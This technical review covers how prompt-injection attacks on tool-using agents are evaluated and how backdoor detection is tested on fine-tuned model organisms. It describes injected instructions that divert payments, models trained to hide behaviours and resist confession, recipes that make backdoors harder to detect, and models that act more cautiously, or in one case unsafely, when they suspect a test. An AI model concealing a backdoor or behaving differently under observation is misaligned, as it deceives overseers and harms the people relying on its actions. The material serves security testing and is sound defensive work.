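Ahmed and Abbas planned to test several families of attack text and several defences on agents with simulated tools. Their harness left the retrieved content empty, so none of that text reached the models. The models did receive two other kinds of attack text, one in the tools' descriptions and one in a summary of what the tools could do. The defences existed only as labels in the records. In 168 groups of duplicate runs, the prompts and outputs were identical regardless of the defence label. Someone comparing the results by defence would have found no difference and might have concluded that the defences didn't work.

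A harness can catch most of these faults before the agent runs. Shaw's replacement requires an exact location for each payload, such as a particular file, email or database column, and stops if that location doesn't exist. It also rejects a payload placed where the user's task gives the agent no reason to read. After the run, the tester can search for the payload in the text the model received. This catches cases where the payload was in the file but the software cut it off before it reached the model.

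Confirming delivery also shows which attacks to count in the denominator. In Shaw's corrected test, Llama 3.1 8B read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and never obeyed it. The other two attacks count only if the tester wants to measure delivery and obedience together.

The older harness had given the same model an ASR of 62.8%. Shaw attributes the difference largely to undelivered payloads and faulty scoring. But the old harness saved only percentages, so nobody can re-score its runs. The new attacks are also subtler than the crude payload it repeated, which Llama may have obeyed some of the time. The comparison shows that the 62.8% is unreliable, but not that the true rate was zero. Others could settle such questions if a harness saved every tool call with its arguments and result.

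### Scores that count the wrong behaviour

The benchmark that Shaw audited counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, whatever the purpose. For example, if an attacker wanted bank details from the supplier database, a purchasing agent that queried the database only to process an invoice would count as compromised.

Shaw scored 258 recorded runs with this rule, which checks only the tool name, and again with a stricter rule that also checks the arguments of each call. The attack success rate was 21.7% under the first rule and 1.2% under the stricter one. Because both rules scored the same runs, the difference of 53 misclassified runs comes entirely from the scoring rule.

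A tester can check whether the scoring rule counts harmless behavior as a successful attack by running the agent on harmless invoices and scoring those runs as if they contained attacks. Any success recorded is a mistake in the rule. A rule that is too narrow would miss real attacks, so the tester can also make the attacker's tool call by hand and confirm that the rule detects it.

Ahmed and Abbas found a less obvious error in their own grader. The grader received a flag showing whether the records listed the tool text as poisoned or clean. If the text was listed as poisoned and the agent used at least two tools, the grader recorded a successful attack without checking whether the user's task required those tools. It could not record an attack if the text was listed as clean. The experiment was therefore likely to find more attacks with poisoned text even if the text had no effect on the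 agents.

Let B be the record of what the agent did and T the label for the condition. The grader computed a result g(B, T), but a measure of behaviour should depend on B alone. Ahmed and Abbas propose a test for this. Keep B fixed, change the label from T₀ to T₁, and grade the run again. A valid grader f must satisfy

f(B, T₀) = f(B, T₁).

The original grader gave wrong results. Among 180 distinct requests, 31 "attack success" results changed when the flag was switched off. A regrade then checked all the requests against a list of the actions that each user's task authorised. It found that 58 of the 70 results originally recorded as successful attacks or attempted hijackings were authorised work that the agent had completed correctly. It confirmed three cases in which an agent sent protected data to an unauthorised recipient, and one in which an agent sent such a recipient a weather report.

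A grader can pass the relabelling test and still be wrong, because it may use a field that earlier software calculated from the label. Ahmed and Abbas's checking tool missed a deliberate example of this. Ordinary software tests had not helped either, because one of them, like the grader, counted a poisoned label and two tool calls as a successful attack.

Another check is to have people grade the runs without knowing which ones contain attacks. Two such reviewers graded the 96 requests that the new rules could interpret. They agreed with each other on every request and differed from the rules on four. One of the four was the weather report, which the reviewers graded as a successful attack but which was classified under the rules as only an attempt. That disagreement is about what counts as success, which a tester should define before seeing the results.

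### How many trials there were

Ahmed and Abbas had 10,200 rows of results, but these came from only 180 distinct requests. They gave four models 15 tasks, each with three versions of the tool text. The other rows were repeats, and because the models always chose the most probable next token, the same request produced the same output every time. The repeats showed that the software was consistent, but added no evidence about how the models respond to attacks.

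The number of independent trials matters most when no attack succeeds. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If none of n attacks succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For Llama's 0 successes in 43 attacks, the limit is about 7%, so the measured rate of 0% is compatible with an attack that works once in every 15 attempts. Shaw reports an upper limit of 8.2% for the same count in another test, using a two-sided interval.

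If the trials are not independent, the limit is higher. Suppose the company runs 20 hostile invoices 50 times each and sees no successes. Treating these as 1,000 independent trials gives a limit of 0.3%. But if repeated runs of one invoice almost always end the same way, the company has only about 20 trials, and the limit is close to 15%. For cases in between, a standard approximation of the effective number of trials is

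n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of runs per invoice and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same invoice. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth about 39 independent ones, and the limit is nearly 8%. When every run has failed, the data can't reveal ρ, so the tester has to estimate it from other experiments or use the cautious figure.

Shaw's 258 runs have the same problem. They consist of 43 attacks, each tried against six combinations of model and defence. The ASR of 1.2% represents three successes, which appear to be the same attack working on GPT-5.6 Terra with no defence and with each of two defences.

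*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) handles repeated runs more carefully. It tests whether models notice hazards that nobody mentions, such as when they are told to mix two liquids that turn out to be bleach and acid. Alt ran 11,480 episodes but only 11 tasks, and treats the task as the independent unit. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% when models answered a question in a chat to 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm, an increase of 33 points (95% interval: 22 to 43). Treating every episode as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of about 28 to 38. The rate rose in all 11 tasks. If the direction of change in each task were random, all 11 would change in the same direction about once in a thousand times.

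Small samples also make defences hard to compare. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attacks per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ASR from 60% to 35%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, whose ASR started at 2.3%, a test with 43 attacks could not show that any defence was better than another. A report should therefore give the number of distinct tasks and payloads as well as the number of runs.

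### Resistance or incompetence

As Debenedetti and colleagues suggested, an attack may fail because the agent is incompetent rather than because it resists. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, found that agents often began to follow an injected instruction but couldn't complete the attacker's task. Such agents look fairly secure if a test counts only completed attacks, but that protection may disappear when the company switches to a more capable model. Testers can detect this problem by recording both how often the agent takes a first step towards the attacker's goal and how often it reaches the goal.

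*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the attack success rate (ASR) should be reported with a measure of the agent's ability. Attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time against both Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, but without an attack, Claude completed 60% of its tasks and Llama only 10%. Llama may have been capable of the attackers' tasks, which were deliberately simple, but an agent that goes wrong early in a long job may never reach the attacker's instructions. A failed attack is therefore better evidence of resistance for Claude than for Llama.

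AgentDojo checks for incompetence by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request. Shaw adds a simpler check, ten trivial tasks that require a tool call. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten because it wrote ordinary text instead of valid calls. Shaw therefore describes the model's security as unmeasurable, although its attack success rate would have been very low.

A faulty test can also make a capable model look incompetent. An earlier report concluded that Gemma 4 12B couldn't use tools, but the model passed all ten of Shaw's tasks. The earlier test environment lacked the files and records that its tasks mentioned. Running the agent without a defence would have exposed this error, since the old harness labelled many legitimate tasks "blocked" even when no defence was running.

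Ahmed and Abbas set aside 84 of their 180 requests because the outputs did not meet the harness's requirements for a valid run. These included all 45 requests to Mistral-7B. Counting those runs as resistance would have made Mistral look perfectly secure, when the model and the harness may have been incompatible. In the tasks that offered several tools, agents transferred protected data in 3 of 112 requests with poisoned text, or 2.7%. Leaving out the invalid runs gives 3 of 60, or 5%. Both figures are legitimate if the report states how many runs were invalid, but neither shows what the agents would have done in those runs.

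### Tests that favour one result

Agent Security Bench (ASB) asks an agent to split a job into two steps and choose tools for each. It then adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection, whether or not the agent chose it, and counts the attack as successful if the agent calls that tool. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa et al., 2025) removed this forced addition but left the attacker's tool in the full list the agent could choose from. The attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 73.58% to 9.25%.

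The higher figure estimates how often an agent calls a malicious tool that is already on its shortlist. This would be useful for studying an attacker who can control the shortlist, but an attacker who relies on prompt injection has to persuade the agent to choose the tool. Running the agent with the attacker's tool on the shortlist but no hostile text would help separate the effect of the shortlist from the effect of the injection. If the agent still called the tool about as often, the injection would not be the cause.

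Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in AgentDojo's measure of utility. In some tests, the payload replaced information that the user's task required, such as the items and amount on a bill. The agent could not pay that bill correctly even if it ignored the attacker. In another test, the agent failed if it sent an extra message along with the right one, because the checking program required exactly one new message. After they repaired these and similar faults, the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. A tester can check for overwritten information by confirming that a person can still complete the task using only the poisoned records and ignoring the payload.

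InjecAgent does not measure utility, so a company that relied on it could install a defence that made its agent nearly useless. On InjecAgent's basic attacks, a prompt injection detector lowered GPT-4o's ASR from 8.3% to 3.1%. The same kind of detector also lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 83.0% to 41.5% on AgentDojo and from 51.7% to 6.9% on τ-Bench.

Even a benchmark that measures utility may use tasks that are too easy to show how much a defence reduces it. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds, so a defence can do well even if it fixes the plan at the start and ignores everything that might alter it. All of AgentDyn's tasks require such changes, and they include legitimate instructions that the agent has to follow. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with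 3.5 in AgentDojo. The table compares results for GPT-4o from the two studies.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo: ASR | AgentDyn: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDyn: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the request | 85.5% | 27.8% | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 41.7% | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
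| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside content. It stopped every attack on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but it completed over half of the tasks on AgentDojo and none on AgentDyn. The tool filter failed for a similar reason, because it removed tools that the agent later needed. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, similarly concluded that existing benchmarks make defences that cut the agent off from information it needs look better than they are.

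These results don't rule out CaMeL for every company. A fixed plan may work well for a purchasing agent that always follows the same steps. AgentDyn's security results are also limited because Li and colleagues used one fixed attack, which they acknowledge is weak against the newest models, and told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. A company that requires confirmation before payments could see both a lower ASR and fewer tasks completed automatically. To measure how much a defence would interfere with its work, a company would have to run the defence on a sample of that work.

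### Real accounts and real software

Most tests of agents take place in simulations. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, classified 40 benchmarks and found that 34 used sandboxes and only five used more realistic containerised or live systems. They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. The four benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, so the rankings could differ without any of them being wrong. Rankings also differ between attacks in tool outputs and attacks in tool descriptions. But a buyer can't treat a good score on one benchmark as a general measure of safety.

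Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested OpenClaw on a real virtual machine. The agent had working Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, all controlled by the researchers. They ran 169 attacks on each of five models. A language model judged the runs, and the researchers also checked for actual effects, such as a sent email, a transaction or a changed firewall setting. The results for two of the models were as follows.

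| Where the attack was | Attacks | GPT-5.3-Codex: ASR | Claude Opus 4.6: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 20% | 2% |
| Local documents | 50 | 34% | 0% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Public code-sharing posts | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| All attacks | 169 | 27.2% | 10.7% |

Attacks in group chats succeeded every time against all five models. Zhao and colleagues traced this partly to OpenClaw's software, which gave messages from anyone in the group the same label as the user's own requests but labelled tool results differently. A simulation that presented group messages as tool results would have missed this fault, even if the attacks were worded realistically.

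This is a strong argument for reproducing attacks from start to finish in the software a company uses. The purchasing agent depends on an email connector, a document reader and a payment system, and any of them could change how an invoice reaches the model or whether a payment goes through. A practical approach would be to search for attacks in a cheap simulation, then repeat the successful ones in a copy of the company's own system to check that they work there. The company should also retry some of the failed attacks in the copy, because they might still work there.

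Live tests still require careful counting. Claude Opus 4.6 has a low total ASR (10.7%) mainly because 150 of the 169 attacks were in email, documents or public posts. Giving each row of the table equal weight would raise it to 30.4%. For the purchasing agent, the results for email and documents would be more useful than either total. GPT-5.3-Codex failed all four tests with repository links, but even if these were independent, the true ASR could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues ran no repeats to measure how much the results vary, and they acknowledge that their judging model came from the same family as one of the tested models.

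With live access, a mistake in the test could also affect outsiders, so the tester should let the agent contact only accounts that the tester controls.

### Models that suspect a test

The realism of the environment may also affect whether a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its measured attack success rate (ASR) will be too low.

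Alt checked the models' written reasoning in SayDo's hazardous tasks for signs that they suspected a test. Most of the signs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test.

If suspicion caused the whole difference, the resulting error would depend on how often it occurred. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Then

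measured rate = a × 24% + (1 − a) × 39%.

If the agent is suspicious in a fifth of the runs, the test would report 36% instead of 39%. If it is suspicious in every run, the test would report 24%, and the company would underestimate the risk by more than a third.

But the comparison is only a correlation, and the setting could explain some or all of the gap if the 24% and 39% combine all the settings, as they appear to. Across the models whose reasoning Alt could read, suspicion appeared in 19% of chat episodes, which had a single question and answer, and in 6% of those in which the model controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 2% of chat episodes and 80% of those with the simulated robot arm. An obvious hazard could also make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

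Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more cautious, either. In one episode, DeepSeek identified the situation as a simulated evaluation in its reasoning, guessed that the evaluator wanted it to pour the bleach into the acid, and did so. SayDo also has no attacker, so its results may not apply to an agent that reads an invoice containing an attacker's instructions.

Alt tried to reduce suspicion by giving the models one or two routine tasks before each hazardous one. The company could mix hostile invoices with copies of ordinary ones. To measure the effect of suspicion, it could run the same attacks with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names and empty mailboxes. A higher ASR without those signs would be much better evidence than a correlation. Searching the model's reasoning for suspicion is useful but not sufficient, because some models rarely show their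 reasoning and others may not write down everything that affects their choices.

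## How fine-tuned test models differ from the models they stand for

Suppose the purchasing company has a check for backdoors in downloaded models. It can measure the check's success rate only on model organisms, whose faults are known, because nobody knows which real models have backdoors. But the fine-tuning that gives a model organism its fault also changes other things about the model. The check might be detecting those other changes, which might be absent from a model with a real backdoor.

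### Scoring a check against a known fault

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and on invented documents that described the model as having the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour.

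An automated investigator then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Since every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, the score doesn't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. It found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with stronger concealment training. Tools that read the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models with weaker concealment training, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger concealment training. A developer who tested only the models with weaker concealment training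 would have concluded that these tools help.

Let D_r be the detection rate for faults that arise through process r, and w_r the share of real faults that arise that way. The company wants to know

D = Σ w_r D_r.

A benchmark measures D_r for the few training methods its creators used. In its average, each method counts in proportion to the number of models they happened to make with it. Nobody knows the real proportions, and some real faults may come from processes that no benchmark includes.

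### Traces of the training topic

Some fine-tuned models are easy to investigate because the training leaves a mark on everything they do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations h in a middle layer:

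δ_j = average of [h_j(after) − h_j(before)].

They then converted δ_j into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these words included "culinary", although the samples had nothing to do with cooking. When they added δ_j to the model's activations as it answered ordinary requests, the model wrote text resembling its training data.

The tests covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An investigator that saw these results and could ask five questions identified at least the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best investigator without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. They identified the details of the training less often, for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them.

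Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by making cake-related text more likely in every context. When they removed the shift from three models, all three got worse at predicting their training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

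Identifying what a model was trained on is also easier than finding a fault in it. If the company fine-tuned its purchasing agent on honest invoices, the activation differences would probably point to invoices. They might look much the same if the training invoices had planted a backdoor.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one unrelated sample for every ten training documents made a large difference. With equal amounts of each, no investigator's average grade rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially one small Llama model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the implanted behaviour.

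### One fault, several training recipes

Later work suggests that mixing is not a dependable solution. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training recipes, adjusted so that a given quirk appeared about equally often with every recipe. Any difference in detection between recipes was therefore unlikely to come simply from a stronger quirk.

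One of their detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracle clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, made it clearly more accurate in two, and left its accuracy about the same in four.

Two other recipes more consistently made quirks harder to find. In one, the researchers altered part of the data from the model's original training instead of adding a separate round at the end. In the other, they trained a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk they checked, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the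 gaps.

A dishonest provider of weights could use any of these recipes. If the company's check works only on models fine-tuned in a single narrow round, the company can learn little from it about such a provider. But the experiments used models with about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the detection rates themselves don't apply to a large agent with a backdoor.

### Damage that hides or exposes a fault

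Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a good model organism:

- It shows the target behaviour when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise.
- It keeps the original model's general abilities, including its knowledge and the quality of its conversation.
- Its written reasoning and activations look natural, meaning that they resemble the original model's on unrelated tasks.

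The reasoning score depended on whether a judging model could tell which solutions to school maths problems came from the model organism. The model organism got full marks if the judge did no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to 80 published models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. The models scored 85.7% of the original model's level on conversation and 46.7% on natural reasoning. The team then retrained all 80 from the same starting model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another rather than to copy a given answer. Both scores recovered significantly.

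The damage affected what investigators could find. The published models had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and Wang and colleagues show one that gave no reasons even when asked to explain its decision. An investigator who relied on explanations would learn less from such a model, even though its hidden rule was intact.

Wang and colleagues also ran nine interpretability tools on both versions. One was the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations directly into words. It improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most, and changes in the quality scores explained an additional 25% of the variation in its results. In 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In these experiments, testing the logit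 lens on a damaged model understated how well it would work on an undamaged one.

A fine-tuned model's fault can be either harder or easier to detect when its other abilities are damaged. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to let a patient's gender, age or race influence its answers to medical questions, and audited 163 versions. Among those with the race bias, a similar tool tended to reveal less about the bias in versions that were less accurate on medical questions (the correlation between accuracy and the amount revealed was 0.49). Among those with the gender bias, the tool tended to reveal more in versions that were worse at conversation (the correlation between conversational ability and the amount revealed was −0.40).

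These are correlations, and many of the 163 versions are checkpoints from the same training runs or differ only in their training settings, so they provide much less evidence than 163 independent models would. Still, the correlations show that a tester can't correct for damage by assuming it always makes detection easier.

Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data, contrary to the earlier recommendation to mix in unrelated text. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the reasoning less natural because the models picked up the style of the added data. For example, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% in the original model. Their unmixed models already had almost no readable trace of the training topic, so there was little for mixing to remove. A tester can check whether a particular model needs mixing by measuring the traces first.

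They had more success with moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

θ_q = θ_original + q(θ_trained − θ_original), with q between 0 and 1.

For one model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 towards 0 raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the original model's. The bias stayed about as frequent down to q = 0.8, but at 0.6 or below it appeared less often than required. A researcher could use the same method on a backdoored agent, checking at each step that the backdoor still works.

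### Models that don't show their stated fault

A check can also fail on a model organism because there is little to find. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 AuditBench models before using them in an experiment. They required in advance that each model show its stated behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of the original model, Qwen3-14B, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points.

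Seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, promote themselves and favour Russian interests.

Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that all their fine-tuned models showed the intended behaviours more strongly than the original model. That is compatible with the result from Kane and colleagues, because the earlier claim covered the Llama versions and required only some increase over the original. Kane and colleagues tested smaller Qwen versions with different prompts and a stricter standard. Some of the behaviours are also subtle by design, and if the original model already flatters people, its score has little room to rise by 20 points.

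The failures still matter for anyone using these versions to score a detection method, because they can make the method look worse than it is. Suppose a method finds 60% of the faults that models clearly show and none of the others. If only seven of 13 models clearly show their faults, the method's measured success rate is 0.6 × 7/13, or about 32% instead of 60%.

The screening also has a gap, because its two requirements cover only prompts that contain the trigger. For example, one model is supposed to uncritically praise researchers at Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else, but a model that uncritically praised everyone could have passed. Kane and colleagues wrote matching prompts without the trigger, such as the same message from someone at OpenAI, and a stricter screening would also limit the behaviour in responses to those prompts.

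### A control with similar training

Kane and colleagues also trained five model organisms of their own from Qwen3-8B. Each misbehaved in one way, such as ignoring an obvious danger in the user's plans, when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. For each one, they trained a control model on the same kinds of requests and instructions, but with only good answers.

They then tried ten attacks to get the models to reveal the hidden behaviour, half of which prefilled the model's response with the beginning of a confession. The model organisms and the controls produced confessions at indistinguishable rates. Without the controls, a researcher might have taken those confessions as evidence that the attacks could detect hidden behaviour.

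Kane and colleagues' own detection method worked better. They fine-tuned a small part of each model's weights on blatant examples of the behaviour and measured how quickly the model learned it. When they trained 5% of the parameters, all five model organisms learned their own behaviour faster than their controls did. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger but does need examples of the suspected behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a fault.

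The controls had only half as many training examples as the model organisms. The experiment on the seven AuditBench models compared them with the original Qwen3-14B, which had no extra fine-tuning, so some of their faster learning could come from earlier fine-tuning in general. Testing a harmless model with the same amount of training would help show how much.

### Side effects in an agent

Most of this evidence comes from chat models whose faults appear in what they write. An agent's fault may be a single wrong payment in a long series of correct tool calls, and few of these studies measured anything similar.

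Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, come closest, because they tested whether their models could still complete email tasks with tools. They recreated four AuditBench behaviours by training on invented documents. In one version they trained the finished chat model directly. In the other, which they call grafting, they trained the earlier model that the chat model was made from, then added the resulting change in weights to the chat model.

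The direct method had a side effect that could mislead researchers testing the purchasing agent. The original Qwen3-14B put the chance that the fictional Tyrell Corporation was real at 3%. After direct training on documents unrelated to the company, that figure was 53%, compared with 18% after grafting. If a test agent made this way paid an invented supplier, it might have done so because it had become worse at telling real companies from fictional ones, rather than because of the fault the researcher meant to implant. Nutter and colleagues measured this with short questions, so its effect on payments is unknown.

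A combined score for general ability and tool use fell from 80.7 to 75.1 with direct training, but only to 77.6 with grafting. Grafting lost this advantage after the models learned to conceal their behaviour. In Llama 3.3 70B, grafting also implanted the behaviour much less strongly than direct training did. The score for showing the behaviour was 42.5 instead of 74.6, so some of the milder side effects in that model may reflect the weaker implant.

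An agent that loses ability through fine-tuning can look resistant when it is only incompetent. It can also be easy to catch for the wrong reason, as with the backdoored coding agent that could no longer solve most software problems. Fine-tuning could change how readily an agent suspects that it is being tested.

### Reporting on a fine-tuned test agent

A report on a deliberately backdoored purchasing agent should let readers separate the backdoor from everything else that the training changed.

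| What to report | How to measure it | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with and without the trigger | Run the same invoices in both forms | Treating an agent that often pays the wrong account as one with a backdoor |
| Task utility | Compare its work on ordinary invoices with the original agent's | Mistaking lost ability for resistance, or detecting damage instead of the backdoor |
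| A harmless control | Fine-tune the same original model on the same invoices, for the same number of updates, with correct payments | Crediting a check with finding the backdoor when it finds the fine-tuning |
| Several training recipes | Vary the training method, the source of the data and the stage at which the fault goes in | Assuming that one detection rate applies to every backdoor |

The control's training data should include invoices with the trigger, paired with the right payment. Otherwise, a check might react to the trigger simply because it is unfamiliar. The effect of the backdoor on wrong payments is then

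(backdoored agent with trigger − backdoored agent without) − (control with trigger − control without).

In a made-up example, a backdoored agent pays the wrong account on 90% of invoices with the trigger and 4% of those without it. A control model, fine-tuned without the backdoor, does so on 3% of invoices with or without the trigger, so the backdoor's effect is 86 percentage points. The control is just as important for scoring a detection method. If a check flags 80% of backdoored models and 65% of harmless controls, it is mostly detecting fine-tuning.

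Results for different training recipes should stay separate. Suppose a check finds 90% of backdoors from narrow fine-tuning, 60% when the training data also includes unrelated text, and 20% in models trained on another backdoored model's outputs. The average is 57%, but a dishonest provider who knows about the check can choose the last recipe, so the company should plan for 20%. A provider who finds a recipe that hides backdoors better could lower the detection rate further.

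## Choosing and combining tests for one agent

The purchasing company can't run every test in the literature, and it would learn little about its own agent from many of them. It can choose better by listing the people who could cause a false payment, giving the tester the same access as each of them, and deciding before the test what each result would mean.

### One test for each attacker

| Attacker | Test that gives the same access | What a successful attack shows | What a failed attack leaves open |
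|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier | Adaptive attacks in invoices and emails, with later sessions to test memory | A supplier's text can divert a payment | A better attack, or the same text in a tool description |
| Tool publisher | Poisoned names, descriptions and outputs, with a separate review of the code | Installing one tool can redirect the agent's other work | Harmful code, or a description that the publisher changes later |
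| Another agent | False messages and shared notes | The purchasing agent acts on false messages | Longer exchanges in which the other agent adapts |
| Provider of training data | Fine-tuning a copy of the model on deliberately poisoned data | Poison of that kind and amount gets past the company's checks and into the weights | A larger dose, another trigger, or poison in data the company has already used |
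| Provider of weights | Training a backdoor into a copy, then running the company's checks on it | The checks miss a backdoor of that kind | Backdoors trained in other ways |
| Provider of weights | Running the delivered model with suspected triggers | The delivered model misbehaves on that input | A backdoor with any other trigger |
| The company's own developers, by mistake | Repeating the environment tests after each change to weights, instructions or tools | The new version is vulnerable | Faults in any later version |

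The provider of weights appears twice because the company needs two different tests. It can train a backdoor into a copy of the model to find out whether a dishonest provider could fool it, but only a test of the delivered model can show whether this provider has done so. That second test counts as environment manipulation because the company doesn't change the weights, even though any backdoor it finds would have come from training.

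Records of a model's origin can't replace either test. A digital signature can show that a file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that such records do not establish that the model behaves safely. Ordinary acceptance tests don't establish this either, since *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that backdoors can survive them.

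The company will find less published evidence about attacks from other agents than about other kinds of attack. In the studies Baek and colleagues reviewed, most attacks went through prompts, memory or tools, and most targets were single agents. If the purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers' agents, the company will have to rely more on its own tests.

### Changing the attacker and keeping the task

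*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets a tester switch between attackers. It wraps an existing agent benchmark and adds attacks while the agent works. The tester specifies which component the attacker controls, which attack to use, and a program that decides whether the attack succeeded. To represent a dishonest supplier, the company would mark the invoice as the attacker's component and check for a payment to the attacker's account. To represent a tool publisher, it would change the component to a tool description and keep the same invoices and check.

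The researchers tried this on simulated customer-service agents. In one test, a malicious customer wanted unauthorised compensation. In the other, the customer was honest, but a malicious product catalogue was designed to extract personal details.

| Model | ASR: malicious customer | ASR: malicious catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 34.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7% | 39.1% |

Claude looked much safer than GPT-4o against a malicious customer but slightly less safe against a malicious catalogue. Although both models are now old, the reversal is a good reason not to choose a model based only on its score against one attacker.

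The paper attributes the rise in attack success against Claude, from 2.7% to 39.1%, to the change in threat model. However, the first test used airline tasks and the second used retail tasks, and the agent was prompted differently, so the figures don't isolate its effect. The paper also reports that attacks often reinforce each other. When both the customer and the catalogue were malicious, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 70.8% of the time, excluding trials in which one of the attacks could not run. Attacks on Claude succeeded 39.5% of the time in the combined test, about the same as with the malicious catalogue alone.

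### A crossed test of a vendor's model

Suppose a vendor offers the company a model fine-tuned for procurement. The company can test both this model and the one it was fine-tuned from in the same environments to find out whether any weakness comes from the vendor's training or was there already.

The first model is a trusted reference, here the model the vendor started from, obtained directly from its original developer. The second is the vendor's candidate. The company runs both on the same 200 payment tasks, once in a plain environment, once with an instruction injected into each invoice, and once with a harmless-looking phrase that it suspects is a trigger. For each model and condition, the table gives an invented count of the runs in which the model paid an account that doesn't belong to the supplier.

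| Model | Plain environment | Injected instruction | Suspected trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 of 200 (0%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| Candidate | 0 of 200 (0%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |

For an attack x, the effect that the vendor's training adds is a difference in differences:

D(x) = [candidate with x − candidate in plain environment] − [reference with x − reference in plain environment].

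For the injected instruction, D = (5 − 0) − (4 − 0) = 1 percentage point. For the suspected trigger, D = (82 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 82 percentage points.

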